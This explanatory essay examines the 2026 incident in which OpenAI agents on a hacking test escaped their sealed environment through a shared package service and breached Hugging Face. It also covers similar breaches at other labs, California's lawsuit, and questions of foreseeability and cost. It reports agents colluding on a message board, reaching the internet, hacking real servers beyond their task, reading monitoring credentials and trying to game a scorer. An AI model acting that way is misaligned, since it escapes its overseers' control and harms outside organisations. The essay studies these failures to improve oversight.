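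The dates of an audit are useful too. If the auditor finished before the company finalized the model, the results may describe a product that nobody is using. If the report came out after launch, the reader should ask whether anyone with the power to delay the release saw a draft beforehand. And if the same auditor has checked the company three years in a row and found nothing that took money or time to fix, the company may be excellent, but it would be worth having a different auditor repeat part of the work.

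## The agent breaches of 2026 as a test of the process

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face matches the second scenario in the coding agent's register, in which an agent escapes a hacking test and enters real systems. The break-in is unusually well documented. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical account, and three outside investigators published 91 pages of their own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two reports make it possible to examine which parts of a developer's process should have caught the danger.

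### How the breach unfolded

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws by itself. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company ran it without the filters that protect its public products, to find out the most its models could do. Each agent worked in a sealed environment meant to cut it off from the internet and from other agents. The agents could still reach one shared service inside OpenAI, which supplied software packages.

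Agents had been misusing that service for two months. In May, during training, agents that couldn't finish their tasks started leaving each other notes on it, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. In late June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the service. Their activity overloaded it, and it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

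*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a new message board and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking tests.

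Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent had broken in, but it didn't know whose agent it was (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI found the answer through an alert on 19 July about a different intrusion, this one into its own systems. More than two and a half hours later, agents read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, and on 21 July OpenAI told the public.

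### What the two reports can establish

Outsiders have confirmed only the middle part of these events. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the warnings in May, the intrusion of 19 July, the performance of the safeguards or OpenAI's own handling of the incident. The public has only OpenAI's account of what staff saw and decided. The embarrassing parts of that account are fairly believable, since a company has little reason to invent warnings it missed.

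Even within their scope, the investigators faced limits. They reviewed about 1,300 agent records, most of them so long that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". They couldn't run experiments on the internal research model behind most of the attack. (GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to the estimate in Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026).) OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

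The two reports differ about the agents' aim. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answers themselves. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained the answers. Keeping the answers off the internet would have done little to stop agents that already had them, though it would be a sensible response to theft.

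### Was the scenario on anyone's list?

Neither report mentions a written scenario for this test, though OpenAI may have had one. OpenAI says its network controls were meant to prevent uncontrolled traffic to the outside, so somebody had thought about an agent reaching the internet. Nobody seems to have considered that agents in separate environments might find each other and cooperate. OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorisation.

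An inventory of what each agent could reach would have been more useful here than a workshop for imagining attacks. It would have listed the package service and shown that thousands of agents used the same login and could write to the same place. An analyst could have objected to that without predicting a 700-agent attack.

The impossible tasks were also easy to find in advance. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (about 22%) had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. A tester could have asked what a very persistent agent would do with a task it couldn't complete, no filters and a large budget. OpenAI might have kept the tasks anyway, since an unsolved task may be very hard rather than impossible, but it would have had a reason to watch those runs more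 closely.

OpenAI had also unintentionally trained the model to behave this way. When tools were broken or missing during training, agents sometimes worked around the problem by breaking into surrounding systems, and the scoring rewarded them for finishing the task. In a later review, OpenAI found that this probing had increased over one of the training runs behind the internal model. The records existed at the time, but OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work rather than research runs like these.

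### Did anyone test the test environment?

OpenAI describes its controls as a balance between security and usefulness, based on what it understood of the threat at the time. It had procedures for security testing and red teaming, but it doesn't report that anyone had an agent as capable as the internal model try to break out of this environment before the July tests. If nobody did, that is a serious gap, because the tests were meant to measure how well the model could break into systems.

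The rebuild of 5 and 6 July is more revealing than the original design. OpenAI blocked the routes that the agents had used, removed new runs' access to the shared login and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Within two days the agents had found another, previously unknown flaw. The repair addressed one particular flaw, although the evidence already suggested that these agents could find flaws faster than OpenAI could fix them. A more cautious engineer might have given each run its own copy of the packages it needed and disconnected the shared service. That would have made some tasks harder to run and perhaps delayed the results by weeks.

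Clearer instructions might have helped too. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software that its products normally use. Measuring a model's full hacking ability requires turning off the filters that refuse hacking requests, but it may not require leaving out an instruction to stay within the task. Still, an instruction is a weak barrier. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents joined the attack even after reasoning that it was outside their assigned task.

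### Who was watching, and who could stop it

OpenAI's staff and software detected many signals. The table includes only signals that reached staff at the time, not those the company found later by searching old records.

| Date | What reached OpenAI's staff | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | No halt that OpenAI reports |
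| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Evidence that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public notice of an attack by an unknown agent | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
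| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

Critics have focused on the decision of 27 June, but the mistake is understandable. Someone on call during a hacking test who sees hacking can easily conclude that the test is working. A rule written beforehand would have helped more than a cleverer engineer. If the test plan had required the run to end whenever two agents communicated, nobody would have had to judge, late on a Saturday, whether this communication was serious.

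Stopping the tests on 27 June might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI did interrupt them eight days later, when it had better evidence, and the agents got out again as soon as it restarted the tests. The restart was probably the more important decision. OpenAI doesn't say who approved it, and it acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the message board by then. Since the breach, it has promised to clarify who may pause work and who may approve a restart, which suggests this was unclear in July.

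OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but no outsider has checked it, and the company built the system knowing what to look for. An earlier page also helps only if the person who receives it stops the run. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent in training got out and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected it within minutes, but according to California's complaint, the run continued for another two hours.

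None of the usual pre-release checks would have covered the internal model, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Only a small number of OpenAI employees used it.

### The breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other developers soon found similar cases. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during hacking tests, in incidents going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured, and that one model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

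The cases at Meta and Google reportedly involved Irregular, a contractor that runs security tests for AI developers. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has also had incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, which OpenAI described as separate from the Hugging Face breach. Neither Meta nor Google appears to have published anything as detailed as OpenAI's report, so it is hard to tell whether the contractor or the developer made the mistake in each case.

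The breaches had different immediate causes. OpenAI's agents got through a barrier by discovering flaws in it, whereas in Anthropic's tests someone had set the barrier up wrongly. The second problem is much easier to prevent, because an engineer can try to reach the internet from inside the test before letting the model in. But at both companies, staff gave a capable model a hacking task and relied on a barrier that did not contain it.

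Hacking tests are therefore dangerous in themselves, and in some scenarios they may be more dangerous than the finished product. A released model will usually refuse a customer's request to break into a company, whereas a model under test is instructed to hack and often has no filters. Developers still need such tests, since without them OpenAI would not have learned that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. But they can treat each test as a hazardous operation with its own scenarios, limits and person in charge, as a chemical company does with a pilot plant.

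The problem extends beyond hacking tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documents dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate what drove the agents' behaviour in the worst of them.

Outsourcing a test has advantages, since a specialist may build a better sealed network than a developer's own staff, who have other duties. But it divides the knowledge that safety depends on. The developer knows that its new model is much better at hacking than the last one, while the contractor knows which machines the model can reach. The developer's monitors may not cover the contractor's computers. And if several developers use the same contractor, an error in its standard setup can affect all of them at once.

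A contract for this kind of work should specify who checks the boundary before each run, who monitors the run, and who may stop it. It should also specify who informs a victim, because each company may otherwise wait for the other to do so. Regulators are unlikely to notice if these terms are missing, because neither California nor New York requires a public report when a developer gives a model to an outside evaluator.

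### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens by dismissing talk of rogue AI and arguing that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

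California makes two claims against OpenAI. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests ran under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. The second is public nuisance, which concerns harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

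Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these incidents may have been minor, and not all are confirmed attacks. The state says OpenAI had made only 27 public by the time of the suit. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that Bonta's office also accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted messages.

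California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements. Even so, an order about how OpenAI may run its tests would probably affect it far more than the penalties.

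OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be singling out one company for a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports and to stronger safeguards. The breaches at Anthropic and Meta support his claim that other labs share the problem, and it is fair to ask why only OpenAI is in court.

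As a defence, though, the reply also hurts OpenAI, because OpenAI could foresee a problem that every laboratory has identified. American courts have also long refused to treat an industry's habits as proof of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried them, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. That was not a nuisance or unfair competition case, so its reasoning may carry less weight in San Francisco.

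The two sides also disagree about who noticed the attack first. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's report, its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. If the company's logs support its version, the state's point is weaker, though an alert six days after the attack ended is still a poor defence.

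No court has ruled on any of this, and news coverage up to 23 November mentions no filing after the complaint. Alabama's attorney general is also investigating and subpoenaed OpenAI in August over what his office called a "complete lack of oversight" (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).

### "Entirely foreseeable", or only in hindsight?

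People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it affects judgements of negligence. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should take a precaution against flooding. Three quarters of those who considered the question beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. A majority of those who heard much the same evidence after a flood thought the city had been negligent. Warning people about the bias didn't significantly reduce it.

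Researchers, lawmakers and developers already knew a lot about these risks before July 2026. In 2023, Koessler and Schuett suggested that companies hold workshops on a model that escapes onto the internet. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, covers loss of control and collusion between AI systems. California's SB 53 already required large developers to plan for models that get round oversight during internal use. OpenAI had studied models that cheat on their tasks for about ten years, and since February 2026 it had treated its newest models as High risk for hacking.

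These warnings show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which is what matters in negligence law, but not that anyone expected this particular event. One reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* noted that people had long ago predicted such behaviour in outline, but not details such as agents recruiting others to give up their own chances for the benefit of the group. Someone has also predicted almost every other kind of AI disaster, and a company can't halt its work for all of them.

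OpenAI's own experience is better evidence, but investigators who search old records for signs of a known disaster will almost always find some. OpenAI reports that on 13 May an agent used somebody's exposed Hugging Face login to hunt for a file. In hindsight that makes Hugging Face look like an obvious target, but OpenAI doesn't say that anyone knew about the incident in May. Responders also see many alerts that come to nothing. Nobody has published how many of those looked like the one on 27 June, so it is hard to say how bad the decision about that alert was.

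The restart on 7 July is much harder to excuse as a mistake visible only in hindsight. By then staff knew that agents in the same test had taken administrator control of a system they were only supposed to download from, and an internal team had seen agents on the internet. A competent specialist with only that information would surely have recognised a real risk of another escape. By the first week of July, some kind of break-in to an outside system was foreseeable by any ordinary legal standard, though "entirely foreseeable" seems too strong for the attack as it happened or for what OpenAI knew in April.

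The precaution was also a small burden, though in the Sydney oil fire case it was no burden at all. Leaving ExploitGym switched off for another month would mainly have delayed OpenAI in learning how dangerous its models were, which is very minor compared with what followed.

### Repair and prevention

OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity has reportedly cost about $500,000 a day, or $15 million a month. Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 engineers onto repair work after its own breaches. If each engineer costs $400,000 a year, that work costs $5 million a month, not counting the value of what they would otherwise have built. Both monthly figures are rough, and neither company appears to have published a total.

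The outside investigation was cheap by comparison. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, mostly because there were too many records for people to read. The reported figures exclude the cost of OpenAI's pauses, extra monitoring and legal work, as well as everything Hugging Face had to spend.

What prevention would have cost is a matter of guesswork. An estimate might include these items, at the same assumed salary:

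- A scenario exercise for the test environment, at the $330,000 estimated earlier for the coding agent.
- Four engineers to build and maintain separate networks for hacking tests, at $1.6 million a year.
- One person on duty at all hours with the power to stop a test, which takes about five staff, at $2 million a year.

That comes to about $3.9 million for the first year, the cost of eight days of OpenAI's review. Even if the true figure were ten times the estimate, prevention would have cost less than 80 days of the review.

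This comparison makes prevention look like a better deal than it is, because a company pays for precautions every year and for a breach only when one happens. The coding agent's register lists an escape from a hacking test as happening about once in five years and costing $20 million, an expected loss of $4 million a year. Precautions costing $3.9 million a year would have to prevent almost every escape to be worth buying. A careful manager using those figures at the start of 2026 could reasonably have rejected the precautions.

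But the figure of once in five years was invented, and OpenAI's later count of more than 80 losses of control suggests the real rate was far higher, even if few of those incidents did much damage. If a serious escape happened once a year, the same precautions would pay for themselves by preventing one in five escapes. A developer has to count its near misses to choose between those two budgets, and OpenAI did much of that counting only after July.
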